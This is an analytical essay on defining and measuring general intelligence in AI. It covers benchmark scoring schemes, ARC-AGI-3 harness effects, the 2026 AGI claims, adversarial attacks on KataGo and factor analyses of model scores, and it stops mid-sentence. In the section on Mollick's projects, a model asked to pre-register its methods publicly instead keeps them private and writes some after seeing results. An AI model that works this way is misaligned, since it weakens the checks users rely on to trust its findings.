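Hassabis is right that general does not have to mean universal. A doctor who can also cook, drive and do her own accounts has a wide range of abilities, even though there are infinitely many puzzles she could never solve. But his standard is too easy to meet if it allows unlimited time and memory. An ordinary laptop with enough extra memory could run any program, and nobody would call it a general intelligence for that reason. The standard should be how much a system can learn with the resources it actually has. Goldfeder and colleagues make the stronger point on this.

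Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "general". A system that could learn to exceed people at everything they do would satisfy most definitions of AGI. Goldfeder and colleagues refuse to call that ability general, though they say their definition is closest to Chollet's. They also leave open which tasks outside the human range are useful enough to count.

### General at which tasks?

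Even in the actual world, a claim of general ability depends on which tasks it covers and how often each comes up. Majumdar argues that the sentence "this system is AGI" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies the tasks, their frequencies, the measure of success and the resources available.

His proof starts with any system that does well at one task and badly at another. The system passes a test made up only of the first task and fails one made up only of the second. Requiring success under every possible mixture of tasks does not solve the problem, because one mixture consists entirely of the system's worst task, so a single weakness would disqualify it.

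Suppose an office requires an assistant to succeed at 95% of its tasks. A program that can do everything except read handwriting will qualify if handwriting makes up 1% of the work. The same program will no longer qualify in an archive where handwriting makes up 10%. Majumdar says that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can have this effect. His proof establishes less, because it uses a change larger than the failure rate the definition tolerates, 5% in this example.

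He also argues that no computer program could inspect the code of every possible system and always decide correctly whether it is AGI. But once an office has specified its tasks and how often each comes up, it can still test the assistant on a random sample and estimate how often it will succeed.

Dhar and colleagues would drop the concept of intelligence but keep that of generality, which they define as a system's average performance over a stated range of tasks. They argue that researchers can measure generality without assuming that one hidden quality called intelligence causes the successes, or that some fixed set of tasks will always reveal it. They note, much as Godfrey Thomson did about human test scores, that results on different tasks can correlate merely because the tasks make overlapping demands.

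They also compared language models' scores on ARC-AGI puzzles with their rankings on LMArena, a website where people choose the better of two answers. Models with higher puzzle scores did not necessarily rank higher on LMArena. However, the LMArena rankings don't measure ability alone, since people may prefer an answer for its style.

One of their arguments is about three engineers who build robots for sport. The first prepares a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The second looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and cannot find one that suits all three sports. The third trains a robot on all three and succeeds. But the third engineer knew in advance that polo would be included, so the example leaves out the unfamiliar tasks that make general ability interesting.

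Their statistical argument has a similar limit. Averaging over 100 independent tasks instead of one makes the estimate of a system's performance about ten times more precise, but only for tasks from the same source. A hundred tests of office work would not show how the system would cope with a flood.

### Too many dimensions

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any single number can capture general intelligence. They see no correct way to divide the many kinds of goals and environments into categories, or to weigh one against another, such as recognising a face against solving an equation. They write that one model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56 while an equally plausible model gives it a very different score. The choice of reference machine raises the same problem in Legg and Hutter's formula.

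They also point out that human abilities depend on a very particular setting. People can achieve almost none of their goals in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and unlike some fish, they cannot detect electric fields in water. Faulting a chess program for being unable to drive is a little like faulting a person for being unable to echolocate as dolphins do.

By this argument, many pairs of systems have no single correct order, but some pairs can still be ranked without choosing any weights. In the example with chess, the maze and the market, an agent that collects the full reward at chess and half the reward in the other two environments would beat the chess specialist on every reference machine, because it does equally well at chess and better in the other two.

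This works only for a limited set of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every environment a computer could simulate and better in some. If two agents ever act differently, some such environment rewards one agent's choice and punishes the other's. Most of these environments are of no practical interest, though, so a comparison can be limited to tasks people care about. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves accept that chess machines are narrower than humans by almost any plausible measure.

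Image recognition shows why they distrust conclusions from a single failure. A program may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle after someone alters the picture in ways no human eye can detect. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that programs making such mistakes were responding consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that these programs understand nothing, but humans also make strange mistakes when they look at optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that humans lack general intelligence.

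Some language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but a model can do this without the other abilities that usually go with such a score in people. The score alone therefore does not show that the model could run an office or calm an angry customer.

How much we can infer from a single result still depends on how strongly abilities correlate in the systems tested. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that reducing intelligence to one scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that abilities are weakly correlated. If AI systems that excelled at mathematics also tended to excel at planning, law and unfamiliar puzzles, a result in mathematics would be some evidence about the rest, even without a perfect way to combine the scores.

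## How is the breadth of today's AI systems measured, and what do the scores show?

To find out whether an AI system's abilities correlate, researchers have to measure many of them separately and then decide how to combine the results. Their choices at both steps can greatly change the answer.

### Ten abilities with equal weight

The most detailed attempt to measure breadth, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), borrows from human intelligence testing. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It divides cognition into ten domains, based on the broad abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll hierarchy of human abilities, and a system is tested on the narrower abilities within each. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI.

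| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
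| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge readily without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4, an OpenAI model, scored zero in four domains. Its successor, GPT-5, earned full marks in mathematics and scored zero in only one domain, the storage of long-term memories. A human assistant uses this ability when they learn on Monday that a client hates phone calls and remember on Friday to write instead.

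A system needs only the skills of a well-educated adult, up to calculus, to get the full 10 points in mathematics. A later model that proved the Riemann Hypothesis would score no higher. The score therefore measures how much of the ordinary human range a system covers, not how far it exceeds that range at any task.

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to favour breadth, but the total still depends on how they divided cognition into domains. Memory accounts for three of the ten domains, and so 30% of the score, while planning is one of five abilities within on-the-spot reasoning. The full hierarchy of human cognitive abilities has about sixteen broad abilities, and selecting different ones would give GPT-5 a different total. The hierarchy is also based on correlations between people's test scores, and a machine's abilities may not group in the same way.

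The score leaves out physical skills and the specialised know-how of particular jobs, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that it does not directly predict how much work AI will automate. They describe kinds of task instead of publishing a fixed list of questions, so anyone can test a new model by hand, and it is harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. However, two examiners could give the same model different marks.

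### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

Under this scheme, a system could reach 50% by scoring perfectly in five domains and zero in the other five. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that such a system would not be half general. People's reasoning depends on working memory and their learning depends on long-term memory, so a serious weakness in one ability limits the others.

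Fourati replaces the simple average with the generalised mean, a family of averages with one adjustable number, p:

generalised mean = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n domains. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. Lowering p makes weak scores count for more. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so mathematicians use the value it approaches as p nears 0. That value is the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. At p = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

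Suppose one translator scores 80 in French and 20 in German, and another scores 50 in both.

| p | 80 and 20 | 50 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 50 |
| 0 | 40 | 50 |
| −1 | 32 | 50 |
| towards minus infinity | 20 | 50 |

The right value of p depends on the work. If an agency can give the first translator all its French texts and send the German ones to somebody else, it loses little from the translator's weak German. But if the work is translating German letters into French, every letter requires both languages, so the weak German spoils nearly all the translations.

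Fourati averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1. Using an earlier version of the ten-domain scores, in which GPT-5's total was 58%, Fourati calculates that GPT-5 scores 58% at p = 1, 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0 and almost 0% when p is negative. The average over the whole range is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

Most of GPT-5's fall comes from its zero in memory storage. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with one-millionth of a full score. The result is too sensitive to this choice. If the replacement were 1% of a full score, the same method would give GPT-5 about 36%, although no examiner could distinguish between the two marks. Fourati also simulates a model that is identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% in memory storage. Its ordinary average is only three points higher, but the formula gives it a coherence score of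 about 55%. Fourati takes this kind of jump as a sign that small repairs to the worst weakness can bring large gains, but it also suggests that the measure depends heavily on one number.

Fourati supports the lower figure by noting that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles. But percentages from two tests can be close by coincidence, because each test's makers decide how hard to make it.

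Both methods set the same standard for AGI, a score of 100%, which requires full marks in every domain. They differ in how they score a system that falls short. Based on the same answers, GPT-5 is either a little over halfway to AGI or about a quarter of the way, depending on whether its strengths may offset its weaknesses. More testing could not settle which method to use, since the choice depends on what somebody wants the system to do.

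### Levels of AGI

In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid that rates AI systems by performance and generality. On the performance scale, an "emerging" system is roughly as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system is better than 90% of skilled adults, and a "virtuoso" system is better than 99%. A "superhuman" system beats everyone. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) recounts that the chatbots of the time counted as "emerging AGI" and that no public system had reached "competent AGI".

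The grid has only two columns for generality, narrow and general, so it can't show that one general system is broader than another. An assistant that can do 60% of the tasks in an office at a professional standard and one that can do 95% would both count as general. A jagged model is also hard to place, because it gets one level for everything even though it might write code like an expert and read a wall clock worse than a child.

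Aguilera Briones tested how much the choice of definition matters by judging one claim against several families of definition. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance supported it, but DeepMind's levels, the human-style test battery and Chollet's definition, which is based on how efficiently a system learns, did not. Economic definitions could not be used to judge the claim without evidence that AI was replacing labour. The evidence dated from 2024 and 2025, and Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so other assessors might score them differently. The results still show why people who agree about everything a model does can disagree about whether it is AGI.

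### Learning unfamiliar games

At the time, tests of learning efficiency were a strong reason to doubt that AI was general. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs Chollet's puzzle tests, has since released ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to play simple grid games without instructions. It has to explore, work out what the controls do, guess what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. In one game, it moves through a maze with guards and patrols. The score depends on whether the system finishes and how few actions it needs.

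ARC Prize first gave the games to about 500 members of the public, without selecting for skill at puzzles. People can solve every game, although not every participant finished every level. The human standard for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it.

The Decoder reported that every leading AI model scored below 1% when the test came out in early 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had set a record of 30.2% by 24 July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, scored either 62.7% or 99.9%.

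ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the two figures come from two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes each new screen of the game to the model, carries out the chosen move and controls how much of the earlier play the model can use. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and compresses a long history instead of losing it.

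The difference is like that between a detective who forgets the case every evening and relies on a notebook each morning, and one who remembers it. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Astra's scores with the Standard harness were also erratic, at 35.2% with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% with low effort.

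OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described running an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with retained reasoning and a compressed history. That model's official score was 7.8%. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

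For someone deciding whether to use Astra, 99.9% is the better guide because it shows how the model performs with the features that OpenAI sells with it. The 62.7% score is better for comparing models from different companies, because they were all tested under the same conditions. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is a mistake, because part of the gap comes from the change of harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this comparison.

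The leading companies' scores have since converged. ARC Prize's *Results*, a table with entries up to 20 November 2026, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. It lists Astra at 99.95%, in line with its Provider Adapter result, so these figures should not be compared with Astra's 62.7%. Many other recent models are far behind. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3, although both tests are meant to measure how well a system copes with something new.

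Astra also learned the games quickly. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This contradicted ARC Prize's prediction that action efficiency would continue to distinguish people from AI.

But the count covers only what happens inside the game, while Chollet's definition also takes training into account. Joscha Bach, another of the founders of AGI research, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet. He expects such a system to learn better than people do after reading far less. By his standard, needing few moves in a new game cannot make up for the amount of text used to train a model.

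ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A shop manager works under none of these conditions, because customers change their minds, suppliers fail to deliver and the job has no definite point of completion.

### The declarations of September 2026

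OpenAI's Greg Brockman was less cautious, suggesting at the launch of Astra that people might one day look back on it as the arrival of AGI, though he left users to decide whether it met that definition, Fried reported. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI, followed with his own declaration on 6 September. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure Astra would fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do.

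The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, then compared the declarations with the evidence in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The society points out that neither man named a definition or test, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. It lists tests that researchers have proposed. In Alan Turing's imitation game, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires a machine to do the jobs that people are paid to do.

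Astra was not tested directly on some of the listed abilities. For the imitation game, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. The declarations therefore went further than the published results could support, though they may still have been true.

Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed a test of ten very different tasks, and would count success at eight as strong evidence that a system's intelligence is general. Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence, and accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts. The objection has some merit, because people are the usual example of general intelligence, and most of them could not pass a test that demands exceptional achievement in several fields.

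Others think the declarations came years late. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language". In 2023 he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the language models of the time were already AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. They required only breadth, so a system that does many things badly can qualify.

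AGI Society also warns against adding up achievements from different systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proof and Astra helped check it, so the proof is evidence about that internal model. A company may have one program that proves theorems and another that plays unfamiliar games without either being able to do both.

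### Do the tests measure what their names promise?

Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A vocabulary test, for example, is a fair, if rough, indicator of general intelligence in people, but a much weaker one for a program that has memorised a dictionary. A benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, can be perfectly reliable, giving a model the same score every time, and still measure something other than what its name suggests.

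For example, Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 37 points because the two harnesses handle old information differently, although both provide enough information to solve every game. This difference should matter little if the test measured only the ability to learn new rules. The Standard harness apparently also tests whether a model can decide what to write down. That ability is useful, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should have it, but it is not the same as working out how a game works.

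Scores on different benchmarks are also hard to compare because they depend on which tasks the makers included. If a system solves 58 of 100 tasks and the makers add 100 easy ones that it can also solve, its score rises to 79% without any change in the system. AGI Society lists the results that OpenAI reported for Astra, including 97.6% on the most difficult part of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work with typed commands. These scores alone don't establish that Astra has a jagged profile, with research mathematics far above computer work.

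A profile is more informative when each score is compared with human performance. A score of 73% on a test of computer use is a weakness if most office workers would get 95%, while 98% on a test of research problems is superhuman if most mathematicians would get 5%. The ten-domain score includes such a comparison, since full marks represent the level of an educated adult, but it can't show how far a system exceeds that level.

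### Whole projects

Most benchmarks consist of separate tasks with answers that a computer can check, whereas paid work often takes many steps that depend on one another. A worker who gets each step right 95% of the time and never catches a mistake will finish a 20-step project without an error only about 36% of the time. An AI agent can therefore score well on short tasks and still be a poor choice for long ones. Checking the work along the way can greatly raise that rate, so a test of whole projects also measures whether a system notices its own mistakes.

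Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tried Claude Fable 5.2 on projects of this kind before its release in November 2026 and described the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. This definition excludes physical work, dealing with people and, as he notes, most jobs. He called the model "Jagged AGI", which he also described as almost AGI.

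In one project, Mollick asked Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service to tell equipment sales staff which parks and water projects local governments were planning. To produce the first issues, it read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of business students had given him the plan at the end of a semester. But he stopped the project before the service opened, partly because the systems it needed were not in place, so the project did not show whether Fable could run the business it had planned.

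Mollick also asked Fable for an original piece of economic research. Fable chose the question, found the data and estimated that new company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. Mollick thought the work was better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. However, the paper was 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked it to register its methods publicly in advance, as researchers do to show that they didn't adjust them to fit the results. Fable kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after seeing earlier results. At the time of writing, no human had fully checked the findings.

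The third project was a website based on a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major errors in the scholarship, but the first version was joyless and the next was a childish game. Each time, Fable fixed the problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it had not detected any of these problems itself.

These are one user's impressions of projects he chose himself, and he did not give the same projects to human experts for comparison. They are still useful because they show a weakness that a test of separate questions would probably miss. Fable knew enough for each task and worked far faster than a person could, but it was poor at judging when a paper was too long or a course too dull. Mollick admits that he sometimes finds it hard to tell whether such a failure came from a weakness in the model, a difference in taste or his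 own vague instructions.

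## Does superiority at one task predict ability at others?

Mollick could judge Fable's range because he gave it three very different projects. Most people hear only about a single striking result, such as a won match or a new proof, and have to guess what else the system can do. That guess is reasonable only if the system's abilities tend to go together, which they do not in programs that play chess or Go. Language models' scores on different tests are correlated even more strongly than people's are, but it is less clear why, or how far the pattern extends.

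### One game at a time

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million chess positions a second. IBM's engineers had designed its chips for chess and, with help from grandmasters, written the rules it used to judge positions. Almost none of this was useful outside the game.

Deep Blue's victory therefore gave no information about its ability at other tasks. Kasparov's skill at chess gave a little information about his other abilities, because he used the same brain for all of them. Stockfish is far stronger than Deep Blue was, but both would score zero on a vocabulary test, as would the weakest chess program ever written. Since every chess program would get the same score, knowing how well one plays does not help predict it.

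AlphaZero looks like a counterexample because it became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go. According to DeepMind (2018), it overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training and Elmo, the leading shogi program, after two. It took 30 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol.

But the name AlphaZero refers to both a training method and the programs it produces. The method starts with an untrained neural network and the rules of a game. The network plays against itself, at first randomly, and the method adjusts it after wins, losses and draws so that good moves become more likely. VentureBeat reported that DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero for each of three games. The chess version played 44 million games against itself and learned nothing about Go.

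AlphaZero's success at chess suggested that the same training method would work for other games that have fixed rules and a clear winner and that a computer can play millions of times. It was not evidence that the network trained on chess could do anything else.

### A superhuman player with a blind spot

Even within one game, a program's superhuman record can be a poor predictor of how it will do against an unusual opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to find weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and it plays better the more positions it examines. At about 4,000 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

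The researchers had their attacking program play game after game against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could find out how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it had no access to the network's internal settings. Its training took about 14% as much computing as KataGo's own. The finished attacker then won most of its games, however long KataGo searched:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games played | Attacker's wins |
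|---|---|---|
| None (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At the highest setting, KataGo would need more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The attacker beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then capturing the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. A human player would see the danger much earlier. The attacker is otherwise weak enough at Go that even amateurs beat it, although it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals.

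People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from records of the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. But after further training, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of its games against the improved KataGo, which searched 4,096 positions per move.

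Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly:

- They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more ring positions. A new attacker still won 56% of games against the version of May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
- They put a defender and an attacker through nine rounds of training against each other. The final defender beat all the earlier attackers. But a fresh attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move.
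- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, and attackers could still beat it with rings.

The rings in these attacks look much alike to a person, and someone who has learned to defend against one can easily defend against the others. But the programs learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never face such positions.

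Despite these results, KataGo would still beat any human who played normally, and longer searches make the attack less successful. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The attackers also benefited because KataGo could not learn between games, whereas a person who kept losing in the same way would try something else. But KataGo turned out to be superhuman only against the kinds of play it had encountered in training. If skill does not carry over from one ring of stones to a slightly larger one, we should not expect it to carry over to another subject without evidence.

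### The monkey and the moon

People have often drawn broad conclusions from narrow successes. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) recalls that commentators hailed Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM called Watson, its question-answering system, "a first step into cognitive systems".

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy", which he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, for the assumption that all AI research moves along a single line with human-like intelligence at the end, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon, when climbing could bring it closer but never get it there.

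Mitchell argues that common sense has always been the unexpected obstacle on this supposed line from narrow to general ability. She also points out that programs often learn shortcuts, patterns in the training data that give correct answers for the wrong reasons. For example, if every training photograph of a cow shows grass, a program may learn to recognise grass and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach.

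But the fallacy concerns what people may infer from an achievement, and does not show that any particular line of research is a dead end. Mitchell's examples include a description of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, as a "step toward general intelligence". Its successors became much broader, as the ten-domain scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 show. But GPT-3's skill at writing text was not enough to predict this without a reason to think that the same kind of training would keep adding abilities.

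The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) described a related mistake in an essay on predictions about AI. He wrote that we "use cues from how a person performs any particular task" to estimate how well that person would do at others (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Brooks calls success at the task "performance" and the wider ability we assume lies behind it "competence".

We can reasonably assume that someone who reads out a railway timetable in fluent Japanese can also ask a guard for directions or notice that the last train has gone, because these abilities nearly always go together in people. A text-to-speech program can read the timetable just as fluently but can do neither. To infer a machine's other abilities from its skill at one task, we would need to know which abilities go together in machines.

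### Language models' scores move together

Several studies have looked for such patterns in language models by treating each model like a person taking an intelligence test. In March 2024, Ilić and Gignac downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed near-duplicates and compared the remaining 591 on twelve tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge.

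Among the models, scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a single general factor explained 66% of the differences in scores. In people, the average correlation is 0.45 to 0.50 and the general factor explains 40% to 50% of the differences. A set of mathematics questions had the highest loading on the models' general factor, at 0.96, so it predicted a model's overall result better than any other test did.

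Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found an even stronger pattern in newer data. One factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks, and each benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor.

Scores on different tests correlate more strongly for models than for people partly because the models' scores are more reliable. A tired or distracted person may score lower than usual, which weakens the correlations between tests, but a language model does not get tired. A test's reliability is the consistency of its scores, with a maximum of 1. Ilić and Gignac give a typical reliability of 0.97 for the models' tests and think that human subtests reach only about 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Correcting for unreliability would raise the average correlation to about 0.75 for models and 0.6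 for people, closing nearly half of the gap.

### What rose and what fell

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the pattern changes as companies release new models. He collected published scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores were missing, partly because developers stop reporting old tests. Eight benchmarks had enough scores in common to compare. All 28 pairs of these benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.82.

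His main analysis used the 19 models that had scores on all five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programming tasks and graduate-level science. The first principal component explained 90% of the variance. Principal components give higher percentages than factors, but the difference is small when correlations are this strong. Five tests that all correlated with one another at 0.875 would also give 90%.

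The fall in Krakauer's title is a fall in the percentage of variance explained by the first component, from 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. The newer models were better overall, but a model's score on one test predicted its scores on the others less well.

Krakauer attributes the fall to changes in how companies built their models. At first, they all used much the same method, training larger networks on more data, which improved everything at once. Then they began to specialise. Some trained their models more heavily on programming, some built models from many smaller expert networks, and some had models reason at length before answering.

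This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Seven models are very few for comparing five tests, so adding or removing one could change the result noticeably. A simpler explanation is that the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, leaving the later models closer to the maximum and to one another. When every model scores about 90%, small chance differences determine their order, and the correlations fall even without specialisation. Spearman noticed the same effect among university students.

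Krakauer reports a further fall to 64% on four of the tests after September 2024, when models that reason at length arrived. That figure comes from only four models, and he acknowledges that he could not test whether it was more than chance. In every period with enough data for a test, he found exactly one significant factor.

He also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, in which a model gains one ability at the expense of another. When he removed the first component from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between tests were negative, and the average was −0.24. But with five tests, removing the component would make the average correlation about −0.25 even if there were no trade-offs. Removing it is roughly like subtracting each model's average from its five scores. The remainders add up to about zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it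 on at least one other.

### Why do the models' scores correlate?

One possible reason that language models' scores correlate across subjects is that some companies spend more than others. A company with more computing power can train a larger model on more text, which improves its performance in mathematics, law and history together. The correlation would then be real, but it would not mean that skill at mathematics helps with law.

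The data support part of this explanation. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, a model's general score correlated at 0.54 with its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. If size were the only reason that scores on different tests correlated, this figure would imply an average correlation between tests of only about 0.2, but they found 0.73. Size is a crude measure of spending, though, since two models of the same size can train on very different amounts of text.

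Later models tend to be better at everything, so Krakauer also measured how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. General progress over time therefore explains some of the pattern, but most of it remains. This check does not remove the effect of spending either, because companies release cheap and expensive models in the same month.

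The tests are also more alike than those in a human intelligence test. All twelve of Ilić and Gignac's tests use text, and none measures spatial ability. Their three sets of specialist knowledge questions correlated at 0.98 or more, so they were almost the same test. Ilić and Gignac accept that this similarity may have inflated the general factor, so they decline to call it artificial general intelligence. However, similarity cannot fully explain the general factor, because verbal tests given to people correlate at only about 0.55 to 0.60.

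The pattern weakens when the tests are more varied. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models Raven's matrices, both in text and in pictures. Scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. With ten or fewer models, that figure is imprecise, but it suggests that a high benchmark average may reveal little about how well a model reasons with pictures.

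In another of their tests, a model had to find hidden tokens by opening boxes without searching the same place twice. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw only pictures of the boxes and 0.99 when the researchers added a written description of the same information. People's scores did not differ significantly between pictures and text. A good score on the written version would therefore have reliably predicted a person's score on the picture version, but not GPT-5's.

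Many of the models are also closely related, because developers often take an existing model, train it a little further and publish the result under a new name. In a sample with 300 close copies of one strong model and 300 of one weak model, any two tests on which the strong model did better would correlate almost perfectly, although the sample would effectively contain only two cases. Ilić and Gignac removed models with very similar scores or names, but these checks can miss related models, so their 591 models probably count as far fewer independent cases. They got similar results from larger samples with less strict filtering, but those samples contained even more related models.

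The remaining explanation is transfer, in which learning one subject improves performance in another. It would matter most for Wang's argument. If training on mathematics also makes a model better at planning, biology and law, then a great result in mathematics is a sign of wider ability. Otherwise, a company could produce a model that is brilliant at mathematics but no better at anything else.

Correlations between task scores across finished models cannot show whether training on one task improves performance on others. A test of that would start with two copies of the same model, train one on mathematics and the other on an equal amount of ordinary text, and compare them on subjects not covered in either one's additional training. The KataGo work was a small experiment of this kind, and it found little transfer even between similar positions in the same game.

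There is reason to expect skills to carry over between tasks more in language models than in KataGo, which trained only on Go, because a language model's training text mixes subjects. A court judgment may contain arithmetic, and a mathematics textbook contains long arguments in ordinary prose. A model that learns to keep track of the assumptions in a proof might use the same skill to follow a contract. But further training on one narrow kind of problem could teach it tricks that work only there. When Mitchell wrote in 2021, getting machines to apply what they had learned to new situations was still an open problem with its own research field.

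### From one score to another

For prediction, the cause of a correlation does not matter as long as the new model resembles the ones in the sample. If scores follow bell curves, the rule is the same as for people:

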